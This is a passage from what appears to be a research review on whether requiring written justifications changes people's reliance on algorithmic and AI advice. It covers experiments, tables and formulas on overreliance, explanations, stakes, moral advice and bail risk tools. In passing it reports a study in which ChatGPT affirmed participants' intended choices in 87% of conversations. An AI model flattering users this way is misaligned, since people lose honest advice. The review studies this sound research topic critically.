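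These results are fragile. The difference between the human and the AI was only marginally significant (p = 0.059), as was the role of comfort with the AI (p = 0.071). The researchers also excluded 82 managers who had answered a question about the instructions wrongly. Among managers with a human adviser, only 23 remained in the group with an excuse, compared with 43 in the group without one. If these groups began at similar sizes, the exclusions removed more managers from the group with an excuse, and the managers who remained in each group may have differed in ways that affected their forecasts.

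The experiment still casts doubt on the idea that every excuse for following an algorithm increases its influence. Managers with an AI adviser felt significantly less responsible for the forecast when they had the excuse, but they didn't follow the advice more closely. In the house-valuation experiment, by contrast, pressure to justify a choice seemed to push people towards the algorithm, perhaps because it looked objective. Someone who expects a mistake may instead prefer a human adviser who can share the blame.

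People may also hand the whole decision to the algorithm. Aschauer and colleagues mention an experiment by Stout and colleagues (2014) in which people who expected to justify their travel arrangements preferred to let a software agent make them. A study that measures only how people adjust advice would not detect this response.

### When the AI supplies the reasons

Older decision aids usually gave a number or a category, and people who agreed with it had to find their own reasons. A language model can also write the reasons, so someone who accepts its answer can repeat its explanation in a few seconds, while someone who rejects it still has to think of an argument. This undermines a rule that requires reasons for every decision, which is meant to make agreeing as much work as disagreeing. In the example with the 15-minute explanation, following the algorithm would again be worth nearly 24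 minutes and keeping one's own answer only 18.

*AI-enhanced Collective Intelligence* (2024) notes that explanations can help people justify their decisions. But it also cites research in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct, and another study in which explanations sometimes reduced overreliance. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) reviews studies in which the mere presence of an explanation increased trust, in one case regardless of its quality. When right and wrong answers both come with explanations, the explanations help people tell which answers are right only if people can find the flaws in them.

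Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) tested written explanations on a real selection task in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*. The 228 evaluators screened 48 proposals and made 3,002 decisions. According to Foster School of Business' *AI in the Driver's Seat*, the proposals came from a 2024 MIT Solve competition on global health equity, and the evaluators included both experts and non-experts. Some evaluators worked without AI, some saw only an AI's recommendation, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale.

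Evaluators with AI were 19% more likely than those without it to make the decision it recommended, especially when it recommended rejection. This figure is the effect of AI advice in general, not of the rationales alone. Evaluators who saw rationales followed the AI more than those who saw only recommendations, but their decisions were no better. Both groups made better decisions than evaluators without AI.

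Lane and colleagues found that people were more likely to follow a rationale when it was persuasive and when it was consistent across the criteria for judging a proposal. A language model can easily write a consistent rationale for a proposal it has misjudged. The researchers also saw signs that rationales led people to reject promising but unconventional ideas. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, a trade press report on research with the same number of evaluators, goes further and says explained recommendations may lead to worse decisions than unexplained ones. The 2025 results support the weaker conclusion that the explanations didn't help.

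People might follow an AI's reasoning because they have nothing better to go on. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) tested this by giving people information the AI lacked. Their 752 online participants predicted whether a company would hire each of 40 applicants. For the first 20, participants and the AI both saw ratings for education and experience. For the other 20, participants also saw a rating for how well the applicant's personality fitted the job, which mattered more than either education or experience. The researchers told them the AI couldn't see this rating.

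Participants made their own prediction, saw the AI's, and then gave a final answer. One group saw only the AI's prediction, another also saw brief reasoning, and a third saw reasoning that reached the same answer in three different ways.

| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI, same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreed with the AI, extra information | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
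| Gain in accuracy from extra information | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

Participants sensibly trusted the AI less once they knew more than it did, but trust fell less among those who saw its reasoning. They agreed with the AI about four percentage points more often than those who saw no reasoning, and gained less from the extra rating. All participants had answered alone first, so committing to an answer didn't cancel the effect. Extensive reasoning was no more persuasive than brief reasoning, which suggests that seeing some reasoning influenced people more than how strong it was.

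The loss was modest, and measuring it by the gain in accuracy somewhat overstates it. Reasoning slightly improved people's answers to the first 20 cases, where following the AI was usually right, so the groups with reasoning started from a higher level and had less room to improve. Still, their higher agreement with the AI in the last 20 cases is hard to defend as good judgment, because the reasoning didn't mention the personality rating and the participants knew why.

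Reasons from an AI might also make people feel that the decision is less their own. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to judge whether 12 used cars cost more than $15,000. Everyone received advice from an AI that the researchers had set to be right only half the time. About half the participants also saw which features of each car had affected the AI's answer. Over the 12 tasks, people changed a right answer to a wrong one about once on average, and a wrong answer to a right one 0.6 times, so the advice made them slightly less accurate.

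Participants who found the AI more transparent trusted its competence more and held it more responsible for the result. Both attitudes were associated with accepting more wrong advice. Perceived transparency was also directly associated with accepting less wrong advice, but the links through trust and responsibility outweighed this.

This is weaker evidence about explanations than it first appears. The researchers randomly assigned the explanations, but not people's views of how transparent or responsible the AI was. The explanations correlated only weakly with accepting wrong advice (0.105) and with holding the AI responsible (0.100), and neither correlation is statistically significant with 200 people. Participants also answered the questions about responsibility after finishing the tasks. Someone who had followed the AI many times could reasonably conclude that it deserved much of the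 responsibility, in which case following the advice would have caused the attitude, not the other way round.

None of these experiments compared people who had to justify their decisions with people who didn't, so they can't show how often people borrow an AI's reasons to satisfy such a requirement. Some of Tao and colleagues' students did something close to this when they repeated the AI's claims as their reasons. An experiment could measure this borrowing directly by varying both whether the AI explains its answer and whether people must explain theirs. If borrowing matters, having to justify a decision in writing should protect people less when the AI explains its answer.

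Matschak and colleagues suggest requiring people to justify accepting an AI's explanation when it changes their mind, instead of the usual requirement to justify a refusal. They did not test this rule. People could evade it by copying the explanation that had just persuaded them. That would be harder if they had to write about something missing from the explanation. In the hiring experiment, for example, participants could have been required to say how the personality rating, which the AI was not given, affected their decision.

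## On which tasks does justification help, and on which does it fail?

Requiring people to write about something missing from an AI's explanation can only work if they are able to put it into words. A recruiter can easily mention a personality rating, for example. But people can also recognise a face, notice that two situations are alike or prefer one jam to another without being able to say exactly why, and their judgment may still be good.

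*Justification effects on the judgment of analogy* (Sieck, Quinn and Schooler, 1999) suggests how having to give reasons could help with some tasks and do harm with others. People who need reasons look for features to write about, and writing about a feature keeps it in mind, which gives it more influence on their judgment. This should improve their judgment when the features that matter are easy to describe, but when those features are hard to describe, people write about less important ones and give them too much weight.

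### When people can check the evidence and state the rules

Justification should therefore help most when people can spell out the steps to an answer. Sieck and colleagues cite an experiment by Gagné and Smith (1962) in which people did better at the Tower of Hanoi when they had to give a reason for each move. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. A reason such as "I need to free the biggest disc" leads almost directly to the next move. The gauges in NASA's flight simulator and the company finances behind a bond rating are also easy to describe, and people can recheck them.

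In *When does explicit justification impair decision making?*, Mcmackin and Slovic (2000) found that thinking about reasons improved people's judgments on a task the researchers considered analytic and worsened them on one the researchers considered intuitive. Both results came from the same laboratory study, so differences between laboratories can't explain the contrast. But any two tasks differ in many ways, so a single pair can't show which difference matters.

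The benefit on analytic tasks is also unreliable. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017) tested for this benefit in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use*. Participants learned to estimate how poisonous imaginary bugs were from the bugs' legs, antennae, wings and spots by making 250 practice estimates and seeing the correct value after each. After 20 randomly chosen estimates, one group had to explain their answer so that another person could reproduce it. The closer that person came to the participant's answer, the better the participant's chance of winning a €50 voucher.

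In the first experiment, with 144 people, the effects of the four features multiplied, so the effect of an extra spot depended on the legs, wings and antennae. Such a rule is hard to state, and most people seem to have estimated by remembering similar bugs. The researchers expected that having to justify their estimates would push people towards simple rules and make them less accurate. In the second experiment, with 110 people, the effects added up. People could state a rule such as "each spot adds a little", and the researchers expected justification to help.

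Neither prediction came true, and people's methods and accuracy stayed the same. In the final test of the second experiment, the results were about 11 times more likely if justification brought no improvement than if it did, which is fairly strong evidence against a benefit. People who wrote better explanations weren't more accurate either.

Hoffmann and colleagues suggest that earlier studies may have overstated the benefit because most of them compared process accountability with outcome accountability. If being accountable for outcomes worsens people's judgment, being accountable for the process will look helpful by comparison even when it has no effect. They also note that 20 explanations may have been too few to change anyone's habits, and that everyone could earn money for accuracy. Participants also learned the right answer after every practice estimate, which probably taught them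 more than explaining could. Judges and recruiters rarely get such feedback, so justification may help them more.

### Similarity, perception and taste

Sieck and colleagues studied a task in which the important features are hard to describe. Participants read pairs of short stories and rated how well they matched. In one story, a hawk gives feathers to a hunter who has shot at her and missed, and he promises never to shoot at a hawk again. A good analogy has the same plot with different characters, such as a country that sells computers to a neighbour whose missiles have missed, after which the neighbour promises not to attack again. In a superficial match, the characters are similar but the story ends differently. An eagle gives feathers to a sportsman who promises not to attack eagles, but he then shoots her with a bolt that carries her feathers.

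Before rating each pair, some participants spent three minutes writing down their reasons. Others spent the time recalling the first story or doing a crossword. The second experiment, which had 128 participants, added a group that rated the stories without a delay. The table shows the average ratings from that experiment.

| Rating of the match (1 to 5) | No delay | Crossword | Recalled the first story | Wrote reasons |
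|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same plot, different characters | 3.8 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| Similar characters, different plot | 3.0 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 3.5 |

People who wrote reasons rated the good analogies about the same as everyone else did, but they rated the superficial matches higher. The gap between their ratings of the two kinds of story was 0.4 points, compared with 0.8 to 1.1 in the other groups. The corresponding reduction in the weight they gave to plot was statistically significant only in a one-sided test (p = 0.03). A first experiment with 72 students found a smaller reduction that could easily be due to chance.

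What the participants wrote helps explain the result. They mentioned single shared events, such as an attack, about five times as often as the overall plot, and they left four out of five plot comparisons vague. They also listed nearly eight times as many similarities as differences. Someone who has to explain why they accept an algorithm's answer may likewise list the ways it fits the case and overlook the ways it doesn't, though no experiment has tested this.

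Putting a perception into words can also impair recognition. Sieck and colleagues describe an experiment by Schooler and Engstler-Schooler (1990) in which people who described a face they had seen were worse at recognising it afterwards. Schooler and Engstler-Schooler found the same effect with colours, and later studies found it with maps, tastes and music.

*Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991) reports the best-known studies of taste. In the first, 49 students rated brands of strawberry jam, and those who analysed why they felt as they did agreed less with expert ratings than those who just gave their opinion. In the second, 243 students chose college courses. Some analysed their reasons, and others evaluated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices matched expert opinion less closely than a control group's. The students who evaluated every attribute also distinguished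 less between the courses, and the same may happen when organisations ask people to justify a choice by scoring each option on a long list of criteria.

Agreement with experts is a debatable standard for taste, since a student who enjoys a jam that experts dislike hasn't made a mistake. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) acknowledge a related objection, that people who have thought about their reasons may have better-informed attitudes. But they argue that people often form satisfactory preferences on their own, and that a reason that happens to come to mind can lead them away from those preferences.

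Professionals may be less vulnerable, because their intuitions and explicit reasoning agree. Giving reasons therefore doesn't distort their feelings in the same way, according to Mind Hacks' *when giving reasons leads to worse decisions* (2013), a blog post about this research. This would help auditors and doctors, who are more likely than students to use an algorithm at work and to have to explain their decisions.

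### What these studies imply for algorithmic advice

The studies of bugs, stories, faces, jams and courses show how giving reasons affects people's own judgments. None of them involved algorithmic advice, so we have to infer from them how giving reasons affects an algorithm's influence.

Suppose a person and an algorithm both have a typical error of 10 units, and their errors are unrelated. By the formula for weighing advice, the person should give the algorithm's answer a weight of 0.5, which makes the typical final error about 7. Suppose instead that the task is hard to put into words, and having to give reasons raises the person's own typical error to 15. The ideal weight on the advice rises to 0.69. If the person keeps the weight at 0.5, the typical final error rises to 9. The algorithm's influence also grows, because the typical gap between the two answers widens from 14 units to 18,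 so the same weight moves the person by 9 units instead of 7.

On such a task, having to give reasons could therefore increase the algorithm's influence even if people trust it no more than before. The opposite should happen when giving reasons improves people's own estimates. The calculation leaves out a likely complication, which is that people who can't explain their own impression may be especially tempted to borrow the algorithm's explanation, and would then give its answer more weight too.

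### Harder tasks

The task, and especially its difficulty, also affects how strongly people follow an algorithm in the first place. Raees and Papangelis point out that researchers often leave difficulty out when they measure reliance on AI. Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021), in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, varied difficulty in three online experiments with 1,500 people. Participants guessed how many people were in a photograph, saw advice, and guessed again. The advice supposedly came either from "an algorithm trained on 5000 images" or from the average guess of 5,000 other people.

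In the first experiment, where the advice was always correct, participants gave advice more weight on hard photographs than on easy ones. The increase was about 0.17 for the algorithm's advice and about 0.13 for the crowd's. The difference between these increases was almost the same in all three experiments (0.036 to 0.038).

Following advice more closely on a hard question is sensible, because people's own guesses are less accurate. It becomes a problem when the advice is wrong. In the third experiment, half the advice was double the true number. Participants weighted this bad advice 11 percentage points less when it came from the crowd and more than 14 points less when it came from the algorithm. So they noticed something was wrong, but mostly didn't reject the advice.

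Bogert and colleagues note that earlier studies found either that task difficulty did not affect people's preference for algorithms or that people relied on algorithms less as tasks got harder. Their three experiments changed difficulty more precisely, but all used the same task, estimating the size of a crowd in a photograph. People can make their estimate easier to explain by counting one corner of the photograph and multiplying. Having to give reasons might help if it led people to use this method, but not if they only wrote that the crowd "looked like about 400".

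Research on human advice also suggests that people follow it more closely when they are unsure. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* combined 129 datasets from 17,296 people. When participants knew nothing about the adviser's quality, they followed advice more closely on subjective and uncertain estimates than on objective ones. But for algorithms, *The impact of hybrid human–algorithm advice and cost on advice solicitation* (2025) describes a tendency to prefer them for objective, quantitative tasks and to prefer humans for subjective ones. MIT Sloan reports a similar result from a meta-analysis of more than 160 studies, in which people favoured AI when they thought it was more capable than humans and the task didn't call for personal treatment.

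These results are compatible because people can prefer one adviser and still be influenced by another. Someone who would rather ask a friend which jam to buy may still shift towards an algorithm's suggestion when no other advice is shown.

### Wrong labels on easy images

People sometimes follow wrong algorithmic advice even on easy tasks, so uncertainty can't be their only reason for following it. In the four studies in *Turning Off Your Better Judgment* (Liel and Zalmanson, 2025), 1,445 online workers classified simple images. They could do this perfectly without help, yet many followed an AI's recommendations when these were plainly wrong. An earlier report on three studies with 1,085 workers, *Turning Off Your Better Judgement* (Liel and Zalmanson, 2023), found that people followed the wrong recommendations on between 8.8% and 26.5% of tasks. They also followed the algorithm more often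 than identical recommendations from humans.

The researchers attribute part of this to normative pressure, in which people go along with a view because opposing it feels socially wrong. Workers who felt uncomfortable about disagreeing with the AI tended to follow it more. Online workers may also go along because clients can refuse to pay for work they consider wrong, and a worker may suspect that the client trusts the label.

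People do not always conform more to an algorithm than to a human. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) reviews research in which people conformed less to robots and virtual characters than to humans on simple perceptual tasks, but more to robots when the task was uncertain, such as judging someone's emotions. A robot that gives its opinion as one of a group may carry less authority than a recommendation built into a paid job.

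Having to explain every label should help with easy images, because anyone who accepts a wrong label would have to describe something that isn't in the picture. Requiring people to explain only their disagreements could do the opposite, since disagreeing already makes them uncomfortable.

### Stakes and performance pressure

Liel and Zalmanson also found that people conformed less when they believed their decisions had a large effect on real life. Higher stakes resemble accountability because both give people more reason to care about being right. But higher stakes give people no particular reason to explain how they decided, so studies of stakes are closer to tests of outcome accountability than of written justification.

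*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 participants answered questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that the AI in the experiments nearly always got wrong. When money was at stake, participants gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one. The table shows the results of an experiment with 843 people, in which those with access to AI could choose whether to consult it.

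| | No AI, no stakes | No AI, money at stake | AI, no stakes | AI, money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 32% | 41% | 2% | 8% |
| Answered correctly | 28% | 27% | 11% | 16% |
| Requests for AI advice (out of 6) | not applicable | not applicable | 5.3 | 4.5 |

Access to the AI almost stopped people from admitting they didn't know. Putting money at stake made them ask for its advice less often and answer correctly more often, but they still did much worse than people without AI. In another experiment, where the advice appeared automatically, stakes raised correct answers from 7% to 14%. The stakes were small, so larger ones might have had more effect. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) argues that overreliance comes from poorly designed incentives as well as from the people who use the AI.

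*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024) found that pressure mostly made things worse. The 302 participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, saw an AI's opinion, and could then change their answer. The AI was right about half of the 24 reviews. Participants earned 50 cents for each correct answer. For a third of the reviews, they also lost 80 cents for a wrong answer, and for another third, they earned the 50 cents only if they answered within 30 seconds.

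Under the penalty, when the advice was wrong, people who had the right answer kept it less often, by 6% when the AI gave no explanation and by 8% when ChatGPT wrote one. The researchers had expected the penalty to make people use the advice better. The time limit also lowered accuracy, because people rushed. The researchers confirmed statistically that pressure affected accuracy, but not that it affected how people used the advice, so the drops of 6% and 8% may be due to chance.

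Stakes may have helped in the other studies because people had something useful to do with the extra effort. Workers could look at the image again, and people answering film questions could ignore the AI or decline to answer. People judging whether hotel reviews were fake had to choose one of two answers, and humans are right only about 55% of the time on this task, so trying harder wouldn't tell them much. The penalty also didn't change which answer was best, since the likelier one always had the higher expected payment. Having to give reasons may fail on such tasks because people who can't recognise a fake review will still find something to write about it.

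### Moral choices

A person facing a moral dilemma can usually name a principle but has nothing objective to check it against. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, 165 people responded to 18 dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. An AI that gave reasons influenced people about as much as a human majority did. The majority was six actors on a video call. The AI was a robotic voice that played recorded answers, and its reasons were one or two sentences about an ethical principle.

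Participants in the three groups that heard others' answers gave their own aloud and also answered on a private form. In the group with the actors, 56% of the spoken answers differed markedly from the private ones, compared with 2.6% for the AI that gave reasons and 0.8% for the AI that didn't. The researchers conclude that people only pretended to agree with other humans, whereas the AI's reasons changed their minds. This is plausible, but the main analysis compared the three groups only with one another, not with the people who answered alone, so the size of the AI's influence is uncertain.

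A larger study with real money found no such influence. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some of the 572 participants discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some discussed it with another participant, and some decided without advice. Those who talked to ChatGPT found it more rational, trustworthy and convincing than others found their human advisers. But they planned to give £25.80 on average, compared with £28.30 among those who talked to a person and £30.40 among those who had no advice, and none of these differences was statistically significant.

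The AI hardly pushed people, so this result doesn't show that they resisted it. When the researchers asked the model directly how much to donate, it gave all £97 to charity in all 20 trials. In conversation, it recommended only about £37 on average, nearly the same as the human advisers, and it affirmed what the person wanted to do in 87% of cases. The recorded voice in the dilemma experiment, by contrast, stuck to unpopular answers regardless of what people thought.

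Reasons also affect which advisers people want to consult about such choices. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026), 121 people chose among three AI advisers for everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for their children. In 40% of cases, they chose the adviser that argued from the values they cared about most but recommended the opposite of what those values seemed to favour. The study measured preferences, not influence, but it suggests that people may welcome an AI's argument when it appeals to their own values, which would make the argument easy to use as a justification.

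### Effects by type of task

In the table, "inferred" means that the evidence comes from studies that lacked either the algorithm or the demand for reasons.

| Type of task | Pull of the algorithm | Likely effect of having to justify every choice | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking specific suggestions for a piece of writing | Strong: students accepted 65% of flawed suggestions | Weaker pull from bad advice, little change for good advice | Tested directly by Tao and colleagues |
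| Following instructions that people can check at a glance | Strong: students followed about two thirds of false instructions | Weaker pull, if people feel accountable for accuracy or overall performance | Tested for accountability, inferred for written reasons |
| Weighing known facts with a decision aid | Varies with the aid | Better answers without the aid, so probably less influence | Agreement tested by Jones and colleagues, influence inferred |
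| Valuing a house from similar sales | Moderate to strong: weights of 0.53 to 0.72 | Possibly stronger pull, because the algorithm looks objective | Tested only through the purpose of the valuation |
| Labelling easy images | Weak to moderate: people followed 9% to 27% of wrong labels | Weaker pull | Inferred |
| Estimating hard quantities | Stronger as difficulty rises | Weaker pull only if people find a better method | Inferred |
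| Answering questions beyond one's knowledge | Very strong: people almost stopped declining to answer | Uncertain; people might admit ignorance more often, or cite the AI | Inferred |
| Judging similarity or recognising faces | Uncertain | Worse judgments of one's own, so possibly stronger pull | Inferred |
| Choosing by taste | Uncertain, though people prefer human advisers | Worse choices by expert standards, so possibly stronger pull | Inferred |
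| Making moral choices | Weak for bare answers, possibly strong for answers with reasons | Unknown; people may repeat the AI's principles | Inferred |

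## Does weaker influence lead to better decisions?

Having to give reasons can weaken an algorithm's influence but make decisions worse, because people may reject good advice along with bad. Whether decisions improve depends on how well people separate bad advice from good and on how often the algorithm is right when they disagree with it.

### When less influence means more accuracy

Suppose people answer yes-or-no questions and then see an algorithm's answer. If the two answers match, the advice gives people no reason to change theirs, so it can affect accuracy only when the answers differ. In those cases, exactly one answer is right.

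In a hypothetical example, a person and an algorithm disagree in 30 of every 100 cases, and the algorithm is right in 70% of those. Following the algorithm would correct the person's mistake in 21 cases and introduce a mistake in the other 9. The table compares people who don't have to justify their choices with people who do, and shows two ways the second group might respond.

| | Follow right advice (21 cases) | Follow wrong advice (9 cases) | Right answers in the 30 disagreements |
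|---|---|---|---|
| No justification | 80% | 60% | 20.4 |
| Justification makes people follow all advice less | 60% | 40% | 18.0 |
| Justification makes people more selective | 75% | 30% | 22.05 |

In the second row, people follow the algorithm 20 percentage points less often whether or not it is right. They avoid 1.8 mistakes (20% of 9) but miss 4.2 corrections (20% of 21), so accuracy over all 100 cases falls by 2.4 points. In the third row, they follow wrong advice 30 points less often and right advice 5 points less often. They avoid 2.7 mistakes and miss 1.05 corrections, so accuracy rises by 1.65 points.

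People follow the algorithm in about 22 of the 30 disagreements when they don't have to justify their choice, 16 in the harmful case (second row) and 18 in the selective case (third row). Influence falls most in the harmful case, and a researcher who looked only for the largest drop would choose the wrong requirement. Always following the algorithm would be right in 21 of the 30 disagreements, so only the selective group does better than the algorithm alone.

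If d is the share of cases with disagreement and q is the share of those in which the algorithm is right, then

change in accuracy = d × [(1 − q) × drop in following wrong advice − q × drop in following right advice]

Accuracy rises only if the drop in following wrong advice is more than q ÷ (1 − q) times the drop in following right advice, where q is the share of advice that is right. This threshold is about 2.3 times when q is 70% and 9 times when q is 90%. If q is below 50%, an equal drop in both is enough to improve accuracy.

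An experiment that shows people only wrong advice can't measure how many useful corrections they would miss by following advice less. In the second row, such an experiment would find a 20-point drop in following wrong advice, so a harmful requirement would look successful. The experiments on film details used questions that the AI nearly always got wrong, so they could show that people followed it too much, but not what people would lose by following it less in general.

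Experiments that include both correct and wrong advice can also exaggerate the gain if wrong advice is unusually common in them. In the writing experiment by Tao and colleagues, half the suggestions were flawed. If one in eight had been flawed instead, the 24-point drop in acceptance of flawed suggestions would have raised the share of correct decisions by only 3 points.

Accuracy also gives every mistake the same weight. In the second row, people avoid 1.8 mistakes caused by the algorithm but miss 4.2 corrections, which is worthwhile if each of those mistakes does more than 2.3 times as much harm as each missed correction.

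### Measuring whether people became more selective

Researchers increasingly measure selectivity with two rates that Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023 and that Haduong and Smith also used. Both rates count only cases where the person initially disagreed with the advice. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch from a wrong answer to right advice, and relative self-reliance is how often they keep a right answer despite wrong advice.

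In the first row of the table, relative AI reliance is 0.8 and relative self-reliance is 0.4. For yes-or-no questions, the two measures combine into the share of disagreements that people end up getting right:

accuracy after disagreement = q × relative AI reliance + (1 − q) × relative self-reliance

This gives 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.68, or 20.4 of the 30 cases. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) reports accuracy after disagreement as a separate measure. When there are more than two possible answers, the person and the AI can disagree and both be wrong. Neither relative measure counts those cases.

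Studies of AI explanations show why both measures are needed. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations with examples made people better at accepting right advice but worse at resisting wrong advice, compared with explanations without examples. *Explain To Decide* (2023) reports that Schemmer and colleagues found that explanations affected relative AI reliance but had no significant effect on relative self-reliance.

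A single score for appropriate reliance can improve even when people don't become more selective. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the effect of explanations on how often people followed the AI did not differ significantly between right and wrong advice. If most advice is right, following it more often will raise such a score, and a justification requirement that made people follow all advice less often would lower it. The best test of selectivity is whether the requirement reduces reliance on wrong advice more than reliance on right advice.

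The relative measures can mislead if justification also improves people's first answers. People who must give reasons may correct their easy mistakes before they see the advice. The mistakes that remain would be harder to recognise, so these people might switch to the right answer less often even if they treat advice the same way as before. Researchers should therefore also report final accuracy over all cases.

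Many studies still measure overreliance but not underreliance. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 measured overreliance, but only 8 measured underreliance.

Advice from language models is harder to score. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that a model's answer can be partly correct, and that advice about relationships or careers has no agreed right answer. Researchers can still measure how much such advice influences people, but not whether those people would have done better to resist it.

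### When people already follow the AI too little

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 1,501 online participants to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. For each of 30 statements, participants saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that it was true. The researchers had adjusted these estimates to match how often statements were true, so about 70% of statements rated 70% likely were true. Participants could search the web and earned 35 cents for each correct answer.

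Participants were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the AI alone (73.3%). But they did better than the AI when it was unsure and worse when it was confident. When the AI gave a probability of 50%, participants were right 62% of the time. When it gave a probability below 33% or above 69%, they would have been right more often if they had followed it.

The main reason was participants' overconfidence in their own information. Of the statements they rated as certainly false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting their neglect of the AI would have raised it by only 0.1 points.

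Having to give reasons would therefore harm such people if it made them more confident, but it might help them if it showed them how little evidence they had. The participants were amateurs, and an earlier study found that radiologists neglected the AI but weren't overconfident.

Participants also made less effort when the AI was confident, spending about 40% less time on statements it rated certainly true than on those it rated 50% likely. Although this resembles automation bias, the same people gave the AI's answer too little weight. Spending less time can be sensible when the AI is probably right, and here it seems to have done little harm. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that seeing the AI's probability made participants' own information only slightly less accurate, mainly on statements the AI rated probably false. Requiring equally full reasons for every statement would take up time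 on cases where people had the least to add.

As AI improves, people lose more accuracy by ignoring its good advice. GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, classified 86.4% of the statements correctly when it could search the web. Agarwal and colleagues predict that people who saw its ratings would classify only 83.0% correctly. This prediction assumes that people would respond to a given probability as participants did in 2024, though they may have learned to trust AI more since then.

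### An accurate tool may not improve decisions

A tool that predicts well may not give useful advice. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) separates three questions about the risk assessment tools that judges use: how well a tool predicts, whether it predicts better than judges, and whether judges decide better when they see its assessments.

Existing tools have some predictive power. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six tools for pretrial decisions, which found scores from 0.64 to 0.73 on a measure where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. This roughly means that if one defendant goes on to offend and another doesn't, such a tool gives the first a higher risk score 64% to 73% of the time.

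In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) tested the Public Safety Assessment, the tool from the New Jersey cases, as advice to judges. They randomized whether the judge saw its recommendation at bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. They analyzed 1,891 cases, in which the judge either required cash bail or released the defendant without a deposit.

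| | Judge didn't see the recommendation | Judge saw the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Released without a deposit, against the recommendation | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Required cash bail, against the recommendation | 9.4% | 7.4% |

Seeing the recommendation increased agreement by 5.6 percentage points. The judge would have made most of the matching decisions anyway.

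The researchers couldn't observe how defendants who had to pay bail would have behaved if the judge had released them without it. Random assignment solves part of this problem. Suppose 60 of every 100 defendants in each group would stay out of trouble if released, and the judge releases 45 of those 60 without the advice and 47 with it. Needless bail decisions then fall from 15 to 13. The researchers can calculate this difference of 2 from the 45 and 47, without knowing the figure of 60.

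Using this method, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the recommendations didn't significantly improve the judge's decisions. The tool alone did worse than the judge at classifying who would miss court or commit a violent crime, largely because it recommended cash bail for too many people who would have caused no trouble. When there are only two options, a tool less accurate than the judge must be wrong in more than half of their disagreements. Weakening its influence in every case should therefore improve accuracy, the opposite of the result in the invented example.

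But the improvement would be small because the tool had little influence to begin with. If the tool were right in 40% of disagreements, a 5.6-point increase in agreement would lower accuracy by about one point, which this trial probably couldn't have detected.

Even a perfect prediction of risk doesn't settle what a judge should do. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, distinguish four kinds of defendant:

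- those who would not be rearrested whatever the judge decided
- those whom cash bail would keep from being rearrested
- those who would be rearrested whatever the judge decided
- those who would be rearrested only if the judge required cash bail

A tool that predicts what happens after release gives a high score to the second and third kinds, but bail prevents a rearrest only for the second. In the Utah trial, judges' decisions conflicted with a recommendation to release in 52.7% of all cases when the judges didn't see the recommendation and 46.1% when they did. The difference shows that the advice had some influence, but not that the additional releases were right.

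Judges also have aims other than prediction. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes research by Stevenson and Doleac on sentencing in Virginia, where judges responded to risk scores but were lenient towards young defendants with high scores. The expected gains in public safety didn't appear. A judge who thinks young people deserve shorter sentences hasn't necessarily misjudged their risk. Written reasons could show whether a judge disagrees with the prediction or with how it should affect the sentence.

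It is harder to tell from the reasons whether an override was wise. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe research by Angelova and colleagues on 62 judges, some of whom did better than the algorithm when they overrode it. These judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases had aggravating circumstances. The judges who did worse were more likely to jail defendants with an address in another state, although such an address was a weak predictor of misbehavior. A reviewer would need data on outcomes to discover this, because living out of state sounds like a good reason to expect someone to miss court.

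### The time that reasons take

In the writing experiment, students who gave reasons spent about three minutes longer on the eight suggestions and made about 1.2 more correct decisions, or roughly two and a half extra minutes for each additional correct decision. If only one suggestion in eight had been flawed, each additional correct decision would have taken over 12 extra minutes. These figures are rough because the times leave out students who accepted every suggestion.

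This extra time is trivial for a decision about someone's liberty but large for routine work. Participants in the fact-checking experiment spent 47 seconds on each statement, so writing for as long as the students did (about 22 seconds per suggestion) would have lengthened the task by nearly half.

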